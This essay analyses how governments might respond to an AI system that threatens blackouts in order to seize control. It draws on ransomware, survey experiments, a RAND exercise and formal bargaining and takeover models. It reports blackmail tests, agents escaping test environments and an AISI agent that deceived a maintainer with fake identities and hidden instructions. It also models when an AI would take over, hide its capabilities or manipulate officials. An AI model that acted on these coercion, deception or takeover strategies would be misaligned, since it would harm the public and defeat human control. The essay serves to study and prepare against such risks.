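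Sophos also found that 72% of state and local government organisations paid, the highest share of any sector. Ireland and Costa Rica are therefore poor guides to how public bodies in general behave. A national government can draw on its other departments and foreign allies, while a town council may have no spare staff or working backups. That is worrying if a local authority that ran a power plant or data centre could grant an AI system's demands.

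Refusing can also be expensive. Veeam describes two casino companies that ransomware gangs attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, and the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days. Some executives concluded that paying is cheaper, which is sometimes true for a company that can absorb the ransom.

Ransoms, though, are usually small compared with what the victim keeps. The median payment in the second quarter of 2026 was $150,000, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). A few very large payments, many from law firms that feared the publication of clients' secrets, raised the average to about $1.9 million. Even the $22 million paid for Change Healthcare was less than a hundredth of one percent of UnitedHealth's revenue that year. Companies that pay such sums give up little for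 a chance of relief, so their payments don't show what a government would do if it had to give up its independence.

A ransomware victim that pays can also still protect itself. Veeam warns that no payment has ever led to stolen data being verifiably deleted and that attackers usually come back, so it advises victims to fix the vulnerability the attackers used before restoring their systems. A government that had given up its ability to shut down an AI system could not take that advice. The system also might not have a gang's commercial reason to keep its word, which is that future victims will not pay criminals known for withholding the decryption key.

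Company executives usually decide whether to pay a ransom. They answer to customers and shareholders and cannot give up a country's sovereignty, though firms might separately concede things to an AI that their government would refuse. Of the gangs behind these four attacks, Conti came closest to making a political threat. When Costa Rica would not pay, Conti threatened to overthrow the government and urged citizens to hold rallies demanding payment. The government stayed in office and did not pay.

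## Experiments on how people respond to threats and to machines

Conti's threat to overthrow the Costa Rican government may have made ministers more determined not to pay. This case alone can't show that, because ministers also had electricity, foreign allies and a reputation to protect, which could also explain their refusal. In an experiment, researchers can change one detail of a threat, keep the rest the same and compare people's answers. But the participants are usually members of the public imagining a crisis, and they lose nothing if they choose badly.

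### When an attack hardens opinion

Threats and force are supposed to weaken resolve by making resistance more harmful to the target. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) tested whether they can also strengthen it, an effect called provocation. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants all read about a tense dispute with China over whether American forces could operate in the East China Sea.

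The researchers then randomly gave each person one of five versions of the story. In the first, nothing else happened. In the second, China shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. In the third, a Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes at an American plane and hit it, killing the American pilot. The fourth described the same passes but ended in a near miss. In the fifth, an American pilot died in a storm during a routine exercise.

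| Comparison | Would use force if necessary | Would accept some economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| No incident, then attack | 40%, then 64% | 57%, then 66% |
| Near miss, then collision | 46%, then 58% | 58%, then 66% |
| No incident, then death in a storm | No clear change | No clear change |

Most of the 12-point rise in support for force seems to come from the death itself, rather than from people learning that China is more aggressive than they had thought. The collision and the near miss reveal almost the same things about China, and respondents rated its strength and intentions about equally after both. The death in the storm did not raise support for force in this way, so respondents were not just trying to justify a loss they had already suffered. The effect seems to depend on someone causing the death while trying to make the country back down.

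Dafoe and colleagues think people saw a threat to the country's reputation and honour. After the attack or the collision, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less to the risk of war. The attack also changed their answers six to ten times as much as being told whether the United States was militarily stronger or weaker than China. Under bargaining theory, the balance of strength should have mattered more than it did.

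However, few people became willing to stand firm regardless of the consequences. The share who would do so whatever the economic cost rose only from 4% to 7%, and the share who would do so whatever the risk of war rose from 3% to 6%. Most of the increase in resolve came from people willing to take some risk over a distant sea. Across the whole experiment, respondents still cared most about avoiding a conflict that could kill people.

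Decades of research on American opinion also show that deaths reduce support for a war. Support seems to fall with the logarithm of casualties, so going from 100 deaths to 1,000 reduces it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Both findings could be true if the first deaths make people angry and later ones wear them down. Dafoe and colleagues say it is still unclear when harm provokes people and when it makes them give in. Their experiment is better evidence about the hour-long blackout in the 72-hour ultimatum than about a second week without water.

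### Whether a cyberattack would provoke people in the same way

None of the five stories involved a cyberattack, so applying the results to one takes some guesswork. Dafoe and colleagues conclude from their review of history that incidents provoke people more when they look aggressive, deadly, disrespectful, explicit, public and intentional, and when nobody apologises. A cyberattack that disrupts a payment system for a day has few of these features, while one that shuts down a hospital and kills patients has more of them and should make the public more hostile. An ultimatum from an AI system would be explicit and intentional, even if the first blackout it caused killed nobody.

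Blackouts also kill in ways that are easy to overlook. Most of the excess deaths in Spain's 2025 blackout were visible only in statistics, whereas thousands of people attended the funeral of a sailor wounded in the 1807 British attack on the USS Chesapeake, and it became a patriotic event. If an AI system caused deaths through a blackout, the public might not regard them as killings. The system could do more harm than a fighter pilot and provoke less anger, at least until the victims were identified.

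People might be angry about an attack even if they were unsure who was responsible. Americans were outraged by the sinking of the USS Maine in 1898, although it was unclear whether Spain had attacked the ship or an accident had destroyed it. After an unexplained power cut, the public might become angry with a foreign government that had nothing to do with it. That anger would strengthen resolve against the wrong opponent and could make it harder for governments to cooperate against the AI.

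A coercer can try to limit the anger by making its demands in private. States often do this first, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest the reason may be that public threats provoke. An AI system could likewise send its ultimatum only to ministers and let them describe the test blackout as a technical fault. Ministers might prefer this too. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence from two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment on Chinese opinion that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act toughly. A prime minister who had denounced the system on television would therefore have more trouble surrendering to it than one who had said nothing.

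Provocation may also help the coercer. In *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024) modeled bargaining in which a coercer's signals of resolve make its target more resolved. They found that this can make the signals more credible, probably because angering an opponent hurts the coercer, and a bluffer has more reason to avoid that. An AI system that blacked out a city could convince a government that it was serious while making that government less willing to give in.

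### Testing whether a promise matters

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues presented a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans with a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations, but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. Experts in the scenario said this meant harassing American forces in the area.

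The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region. They also varied whether China had respected an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands for five years or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then advised the government on how to answer, with options from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

They also estimated how likely China was to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused, and even if it gave up the islands. These estimates correspond closely to t and a in the inequality, the chances of punishment after refusing and after complying.

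China's good record with Vietnam made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. It increased their trust in the promise without making them doubt the threat. This supports the idea that doubtful assurances reduce compliance, but the effect was modest. China's record alone accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how firmly people wanted to respond.

Greater Chinese strength made the threat about 0.4 points more believable and the promise about 0.2 points less believable on five-point scales. The first effect outweighed the second, so respondents resisted a strong China less than a weak one. An AI system could therefore gain from becoming more powerful, contrary to the earlier illustration in which extra power made a government harder to coerce.

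Cebul and colleagues give a reason why the result might reverse. Their typical respondent thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra strength could still make the threat much more believable. If a target already believes the threat, more strength adds little to its credibility but can still make the promise less believable. A government that had just seen a city lose power might already be convinced.

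A single kept agreement was enough to change people's answers, which could matter if ten governments received the same ultimatum. An AI system could be generous to the first government that yielded and point to it as an example for the others. However, China had kept its promise to Vietnam for five years, whereas the other governments would have seen only a day or two of good behaviour from a system that was still making demands of them.

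The American respondents were also deciding about islands that another country administered. The United States could have given up the islands and still kept its armed forces and its ability to refuse the next demand. Respondents might have trusted China's record much less if the concession had left the United States with no way to respond to a broken promise.

### Offers that make people angrier

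The inequality assumes that control has a value V that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Sacred values, which for some people include holy land, do not fit that assumption. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Palestinians and Israelis on compromises over issues they considered sacred. Adding a material incentive to a compromise increased violent opposition to it. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

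Many earlier studies of sacred values used American college students, who had no personal stake in the questions. *Reframing Sacred Values* draws on random samples of three groups deeply involved in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and on interviews with leaders. These people knew what a concession would mean for them. But saying that you support violence is still much easier than taking part in it.

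An AI system might offer cures for diseases, or great wealth, in return for control of its off switch. If people considered human control sacred, such an offer could strengthen their opposition, perhaps because it would look like a bribe. The system might have little else to offer, because a symbolic compromise works when the other side gives up something it visibly cares about, and people might not believe that a machine cared about anything.

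Human control over the future may not be sacred in this sense. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran 2025) lists immunity to material trade-offs and resistance to social influence among the signs of a sacred value. People already let software make decisions for them because it is cheaper or more convenient, so they do not treat every piece of control as sacred. National sovereignty is a better candidate. Atran reports that leaders and populations reject peace deals that involve it, regardless of how sure they are of the other side's intentions or who guarantees the deal.

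If that is right, the assurances in the experiment about China would matter much less when a country's independence was at stake. The response might depend on how people understood the demand. They might see a request for "operational autonomy" in the electricity system as ordinary automation, but they would see an order to surrender the country permanently as conquest.

To find out whether people would insist on human control of AI whatever they were offered, pollsters would have to offer something in exchange, raise the offer, and see whether opposition fell, stayed the same or grew. Asking only whether people want humans to stay in control is not enough. Most people want to keep their savings, for example, but would spend them to save a child. The Ukrainian polls come closer, because they asked about giving up territory in exchange for peace. Support for refusing every concession fell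 sharply as the war went on, so for many Ukrainians the refusal was less absolute than it sounded.

Critics of this research argue that such values are only "pseudo-sacred", because people will trade them to save many lives. This objection seriously weakens the case that sacred values would lead people to resist a threat to water and power, since the AI system would be offering to save lives. Atran replies that in real conflicts people fight, die and sacrifice even their families for these values. His research group studied fighters in Iraq, including members of Islamic State and the Kurdish PKK, and found signs that both groups were more willing than regular soldiers to fight regardless of the consequences.

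Those fighters had joined movements that demanded sacrifice, so they are an unusual sample. They were also risking their own lives, whereas a minister who refused the ultimatum would mostly be risking the lives of strangers, many of whom might prefer to give in.

How people understand the choice could also matter. According to Atran, studies in several cultures found that people would let most hostages die if the response was military, but few or none if it was diplomatic. People who depended on an AI system for their water would be in much the same position as the hostages, so voters might accept many more deaths if their government said it was at war with the system than if it said talks had failed.

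Atran also suggests that Britain refused to negotiate in 1940 because of a deep commitment to its values and identity. The War Cabinet minutes fit this only partly, since Churchill was still comparing what Britain might lose under each option. He may have regarded independence as sacred but been willing to bargain over territory.

Even in the conflict that produced the best-known evidence for sacred values, people were open to many bargains. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports that, of 256 possible deals, representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 to the status quo. Both groups generally preferred deals with practical benefits for daily life, such as freedom of movement, to deals that created an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains. An AI system might conclude that it should promise people an ordinary life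 and say as little as possible about sovereignty.

### Unfair offers from people and computers

The experiments so far involve human opponents. In the ultimatum game, which Sechser adapted for his theory of coercion, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. People often reject offers they find unfair, giving up money to punish the proposer, although someone who cared only about money would accept even a tiny share.

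Sanfey and colleagues found in 2003 that subjects rejected unfair offers from other people more often than the same offers from computers. If only the money had mattered, the source of the offer should have made no difference. The result suggests that people feel less insulted by a machine and so might give in to one more readily.

People may also treat the two kinds of offer differently because rejecting a person's offer takes money away from someone who wanted it, while rejecting a computer's offer punishes nobody. A program that only generates offers has no use for the money. An AI system trying to avoid being shut down would have something to lose, so people would have more reason to reject its terms than those of the computer in the 2003 experiment. On this reading, people might resent the AI as much as a human coercer once they saw that it wanted something, whereas the first reading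 implies that they would still resent it less.

Which of these readings is right may depend on whether people see the AI system as more like a hostile pilot or a storm. In the experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, people became more willing to fight after a pilot died in a confrontation with a Chinese pilot, but not after a pilot died in a storm. If people saw the AI system as something like a storm, they would have nobody to be angry with and would probably concentrate on getting the electricity back. They might see it more as a hostile pilot if it named its demands, set a deadline and punished refusal. The 2003 subjects had no reason to see their computer that way, so they are poor guides to how people would react to an AI that argued with them.

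Experimenters could test this by having subjects play against a modern AI agent that explained its offers and lost something when they said no. They could also vary whether a human company profited from the deal. People might be much angrier if they thought the system's owners had arranged the threat, and their anger would then have a human target.

A government that felt less anger would not necessarily yield. Ministers could calmly refuse because they judged that losing control permanently would be worse than the damage they expected. Anger might even make them act too early, for instance by bombing a data centre before engineers had secured the water supply. But if much of a country's resolve normally comes from the wish not to be humiliated, its government would have one less reason to refuse a coercer that humiliated nobody.

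### Whether leaders would answer as the public did

Most of these studies tested ordinary people, who differ from ministers in ways that could make ministers either more or less likely to yield. Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that political elites are more patient, better at anticipating what an opponent will do, and less inclined to gamble when they face a loss. Patience and foresight should make leaders worry more about what an AI system would do after they complied. Their reluctance to gamble could instead lead them to accept a certain loss of control rather than risk a disaster. When the researchers looked only at the respondents who most resembled policy-makers, the results were similar, but those respondents were not responsible for governing a country.

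The difference in stakes is a harder problem. A player who rejects an unfair offer in the ultimatum game gives up a small sum, and a survey respondent who says China's demand should be rejected at all costs gives up nothing. A government that refused the AI system could be accepting the deaths of thousands of its own citizens. Even leaders do not always act on the resolve they express, as Iran and Japan showed.

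Specialists have also misjudged resolve when they had real armies to study. The director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2022 that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. In 2021, Afghan forces collapsed after the United States had equipped them for two decades. Atran blames such errors on a failure to measure people's commitments and thinks better surveys would help. They might, but he and his colleagues developed their measures in conflicts between human groups, and people might not feel the same commitment if their opponent were a machine that also ran their water supply.

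Strong feelings also do not always lead to action. *Political repression motivates anti-government violence* reports studies in which repression made people more willing to use violence against a government. But repression can also stop them from organising, for example by jailing opposition leaders, so their anger may have no visible effect for a long time. Similarly, if an AI system controlled the phone network, millions of people might want their government to hold out but have no way to tell it before the deadline.

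## Exercises, incidents and what changes when the coercer is an AI

Crisis exercises are a little closer to real decisions than surveys are, because officials meet, receive bad news and have to recommend a response to a president. In spring 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, began running Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which AI agents that nobody controls attack the United States.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

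*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. Each lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players acting as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts at RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computers around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want.

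The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so blaming the wrong attacker could ruin its response.

A government could not trust an ultimatum's claim about who was responsible, because a hostile state could pose as a rogue AI, or vice versa. Ministers might spend much of the 72 hours trying to find out who had sent it.

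All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk. Private companies, some of them foreign, had built and installed the machines. In the second half, every group also wanted to attack the agents. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players doubted that any response would work once the agents had spread so far.

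The agents never communicated with the players or demanded anything, so the exercise did not test whether officials would comply. It suggests that officials might accept a lot of disruption to stop a rogue AI, since the players were prepared to switch off some of the services that an AI coercer would threaten. But the players expected to choose which services went off and for how long, and nobody would die in real life. RAND also recruited partly among people already interested in AI policy, who may fear losing control of AI more than a typical minister does.

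### Blackmail tests and real incidents

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, Claude came closer to coercion when it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. In Schelling's terms this was deterrence, because the threat was meant to keep the executive from shutting Claude down. Developers have since replaced the models in those tests, so the results show that such behaviour was possible but don't measure how common it is now.

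In 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. In each, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

Another incident, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is more relevant because the agent needed a person's consent. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its testers deliberately gave agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that infecting an open-source software project would help it break into its assigned target. It submitted malicious code,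 which the project's maintainer would have to approve.

A student warned the maintainer about the code. The agent argued with him, altered the code to hide what it had done, and used a second fake identity to vouch for the first. The student began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected it. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) stresses that nobody had told the agent to deceive people.

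Such behaviour was uncommon but not unique to that run. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs that AISI reviewed. AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled this and said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

Like the AI system in the 72-hour ultimatum, the agent could not take what it wanted and had to get someone to agree. But it relied on deception and persistence, and the maintainer lost nothing by refusing, so his answer is weak evidence about resolve. None of these incidents involved a demand on a state.

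### Whether a blackout would hurt the AI

An AI system needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians, so an AI that cut off a country's power could disable itself. A ransomware gang does not have this problem, because it does not need its victim's computers. A government might reasonably suspect that an AI threatening to cut off its power was bluffing.

The system could avoid much of the harm to itself by blacking out homes while supplying its own data centre, or by running from a data centre abroad. A stored copy could also remain intact on a disk for a year, whereas people without water begin to die within days. But someone would still have to restore the power and start the copy, and the survivors might well refuse.

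Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how much leverage people get from an AI's dependence on them. People and an AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that does not care about people gives them resources only to keep their help, or to avoid damage they could do to it. A deal that leaves people better off than they were before AI is possible only if

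x < (1 − θ) + γ

Here x is the share of resources people need to be that well off, θ is the fraction of its full output the AI could produce without them, and γ is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the same output.

Suppose the AI could produce 70% as much without people. It would then give up at most 30% of the resources to keep their help. If people needed 40%, its dependence on them alone would not protect them. If they could also do damage worth 20% of its output, the most it would give up would rise to 50%, and an acceptable deal would become possible.

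Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. An AI with robots that could maintain power stations and make chips would need few people, and bombing one data centre would destroy a smaller share of the AI's productive capacity. These assumptions are plausible, but the model does not prove them. Power stations and chip factories still need human workers, so an ultimatum in the near future would come from a system that a blackout could seriously disrupt. A counter-threat like Iran's would also be most useful then.

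### Whether a government could believe its promises

An AI system might keep its promise because doing so took few of its resources. If AI made the economy vastly larger, feeding everyone might take a tiny part of it. Mohseni accepts that people would be safe if the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything they had. But an AI with an open-ended goal could find a use for every field and power station, so it would lose something by leaving any of them to people. It could take them without being hostile to people, just as the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, without anyone needing to dislike the animals.

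The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) hope that law could make cooperation worthwhile for both sides. They would let AI systems make contracts and own property, because trade creates value over the long run, whereas violence destroys it. They admit that these rights would not rule out a catastrophic conflict. Mohseni objects that the rights would restrain an AI only while trading was worth more to it than breaking the deal. Enforcing the law against a far stronger AI would also require another AI or some constraint within the stronger one. Legal rights might therefore do more to prevent an ultimatum than to make the AI's promises believable, since an AI with valuable contracts would have more to lose by issuing an ultimatum.

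Smaller agreements to limit the harm could be difficult too. Two countries at war can agree to spare hospitals because both have hospitals. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that such limits depend on similarities that each side expects the other to respect. An AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory that a government could agree not to attack, so the government could offer little restraint in return.

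A government might, however, be able to examine an AI coercer in a way that nobody could examine Hitler. The company that built the system might still have a copy. Engineers could run the copy thousands of times in a simulation where it had already gained permanent control and see whether it kept its word, which could be better evidence than a reputation.

Testing the company's copy would still be far from conclusive. Somani and colleagues warn that AI models may behave differently when people are testing them. Goldstein adds that nobody fully understands how these systems reach their decisions and that they can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. Ruling a country would be extremely unfamiliar. The escaped system might also have changed so much that the copy was a poor guide to it.

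Even an honest promise might not last, because AI systems get copied and modified. In Mohseni's model, versions that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than versions that leave some to people. The versions that share survive only if the expected penalty for not sharing is larger than what they give away.

Suppose the generous versions give up 30% of their resources to people, and monitors catch selfish versions 80% of the time and confiscate half of what they have. The expected penalty for selfishness is 40%, which is more than the generous versions give up, so the generous versions prevail. If the monitors catch only half of the selfish versions, the expected penalty falls to 25% and the selfish versions take over. People who had surrendered control could not impose the penalty themselves. They would have to hope that the AI systems policed each other, or that the original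 system kept tight control over its copies. If neither happened, the danger of having complied would grow over time.

Mohseni concludes that people should build ways to hold an AI to its promises while they can still halt its development. Under the 72-hour ultimatum, states would give up the power to halt it before they had built them.

### Seizing control without a threat

An ultimatum gives a government time to change passwords, isolate data centres and send soldiers to guard substations. An AI system that expected to win might therefore prefer to take control without warning. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

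Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a self-interested AI would take over rather than comply. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period it keeps running. If it complies, people shut it down with probability p in each period, and it earns nothing afterwards. If it takes over, it pays a one-off cost K and runs forever. As in Fearon's model, δ is the discount factor. Taking over is better when

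K < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − p))

The first term on the right is the value of running forever after a takeover, and the second is the value of complying and risking shutdown.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Chance of shutdown each period (p) | Takes over if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 periods of reward |
| 0.99 | 10% | 89.8 periods |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 periods |
| 0.9 | 1% | Never |
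| 0.5 | 50% | Never |

Patient AI systems have the most to gain from taking over. A higher chance of shutdown also makes taking over more attractive, so a government that shut down more systems in response to early warning signs could give the rest a stronger motive to resist.

In Saklakov's model, if an AI would lose nothing by taking over and both sides know this, people should shut it down first, and no peaceful outcome is stable. Real governments would seldom know an AI's motives so clearly. The model treats an aligned AI as one that would lose an enormous amount by taking over, so its conclusion that aligned systems never rebel follows from that assumption.

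The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the system shut down with nothing. With the numbers in the first row, complying is worth about 50 periods of reward and a successful takeover is worth 99. The system would then need a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even if trying had no other downside.

The AI in Saklakov's model cannot make threats, but a rough extension using the same numbers shows when it might. Suppose that issuing an ultimatum that governments reject raises the AI's chance of being shut down from 1% to 10% per period, because people then know it is hostile. Its future under human control would then be worth about nine periods instead of 50. If it would get the 99 periods when governments yielded, the ultimatum would beat staying quiet only if the AI thought they were at least 46% likely to yield. It might therefore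 never issue an ultimatum to governments known for their resolve.

By the same numbers, refusing could also be dangerous. After a failed ultimatum, the system would have so little to lose that a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success would look better to it than complying. A government that planned to refuse would need to be ready for such an attempt.

Goldstein considers AI of roughly human-level power and sets aside systems that would be certain to win, because bargaining theory explains little about such unequal contests. When neither side is certain to win, both could misjudge their chances. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to end up with 56% of the original total by fighting. Together they expect 112%, so no peaceful division can satisfy both.

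Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely with AI because AI systems' abilities are hard to measure, there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from, and officials may assume that a machine will always obey. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) traces some avoidable conflicts to uncertainty about what the other side wants and can do, and warns that general advances in AI may not solve the problem. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise treats bargaining as a separate skill that an otherwise capable system might lack. An AI system could therefore send an ultimatum because it misjudged how governments would respond.

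### Demands that do not look permanent

States can resist a permanent loss only if they recognise it. An order to hand over every password within 72 hours is easy to recognise, but an AI system could make less obvious requests. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to prepare for advanced systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. An engineer might let the system install its own updates to stop a series of power cuts, without realising that the updates would disable manual control.

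The AISI agent tried something similar on a small scale. It presented its code as a helpful update, and by approving it the maintainer would have granted far more than he intended. It also tried to manipulate his AI coding assistant by hiding instructions in a message to him. Ministers who relied on AI tools to explain a demand could have those tools manipulated in the same way.

But AI tools can also help to expose a trick. The student used Claude to help analyse the malicious code, even though an agent running a Claude model had written it. Large concessions are also harder to disguise, because lawyers would read a law that abolished the power to order a shutdown, and a parliament would normally debate it. The danger is probably greatest with technical permissions that few people understand.

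Whether a concession is reversible can also depend on how capable the system is. A government can take back computers it lent to a weak system, but perhaps not to a strong one. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such systems have reason to appear weaker than they are. They hide their ability whenever they would lose less by hiding it than the value of continuing to run multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 and tests catch 60% of attempts, a system will give up as much as 40 to hide.

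In the model, even well-meaning systems hide their abilities if they value continuing to operate, so a government that caught a system doing this could not conclude that it was hostile. This result holds only if highly capable systems are fairly rare, and better tests would weaken it. But it gives ministers a reason to treat a loan of computing power as possibly permanent, even when the system asking for it seems to have modest abilities.

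### Who would decide

A government controls only some of the ways to shut down an AI system. The company that owns the data centre can turn off the machines, the electricity supplier can disconnect the building, and an army can destroy it. If any one of these actions would be enough, the AI needs all three parties to give way.

But if the system only needs a safe place to run, one willing host is enough. Mohseni examines a case in which an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people. The groups undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Suppose that place is worth 30 to the AI and hosting it would cost a country 5. A country with no competitors could bargain for close to 30, but ten competing countries would drive the price down towards 5.

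They could avoid this by bargaining together. A single country that controlled something essential, such as the most advanced chips, would also have a strong position, but it might use it only for its own benefit. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group that controls what the AI needs remains better off than before AI until the system is nearly independent, while everyone else loses that protection much earlier. A government with such leverage might truthfully tell its voters that it had secured good terms, even if those terms left people elsewhere worse off.

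Companies could also make their own deals with the AI. The Robot Insurgency players expected to rely on private firms to shut machines down and to understand the AI. Executives have often paid ransoms to get their systems working again, and an AI could offer to spare a company's customers if the company left certain machines running. The company might regard this as a business decision and tell the government afterwards. Requiring official approval for such deals would help only if companies could still reach the officials.

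The AISI agent approached one individual because his approval was all it needed. Larger organisations can require several people to agree to a dangerous change, which makes it harder to get approval through deception or intimidation. The same rule could slow an emergency shutdown, though, so an organisation might want to require several approvals for giving control away but not for taking it back.

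Some of the people deciding whether to yield might not see AI control as a disaster. Goldstein proposes that governments consider giving AI systems citizenship or territory to make war less likely. He offers this as a peaceful reform rather than a response to threats, and it falls far short of permanent control over a country. But AI systems can copy themselves, so AI citizens could eventually outnumber human voters and legally end human control. People living under a corrupt or violent government might even welcome an AI that promised to run the water supply honestly, and appeals to national independence would not persuade those who had never felt free.

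### Rivals under the same threat

A threat to every country could bring rivals together. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players said cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI and wanted a private channel to Beijing in place beforehand. A system that escaped in either country could reach the other within seconds, so neither could protect itself alone.

The same players worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this. Deterring China conflicts with cooperating with it, because China could mistake American troops sent to discourage an attack on Taiwan for preparations for war, just when the two governments needed to share information about their networks. All the players were advising an American president, and nobody represented the Chinese government, which might have suspected that the rogue AI was an American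 weapon.

An AI system could use this distrust by offering each government a private deal. It might promise that the first government to accept would keep its electricity while its rivals lost theirs. A government that expected its rival to accept would have reason to accept first, even if both would prefer that everyone refused. But the promise would be unreliable, because once the system had a secure place to run, it would no longer need to reward the government hosting it.

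Other countries could also make it dangerous to accept the ultimatum. Goldstein notes that Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Governments that had refused the ultimatum might attack the data centres of one that accepted, and a credible threat to do so could discourage anyone from accepting. To be credible, the threat would have to come before the first government gave in, and the countries making it would have to agree on what counted as giving in. Even then, a mistaken accusation could start a war between countries that had both refused.
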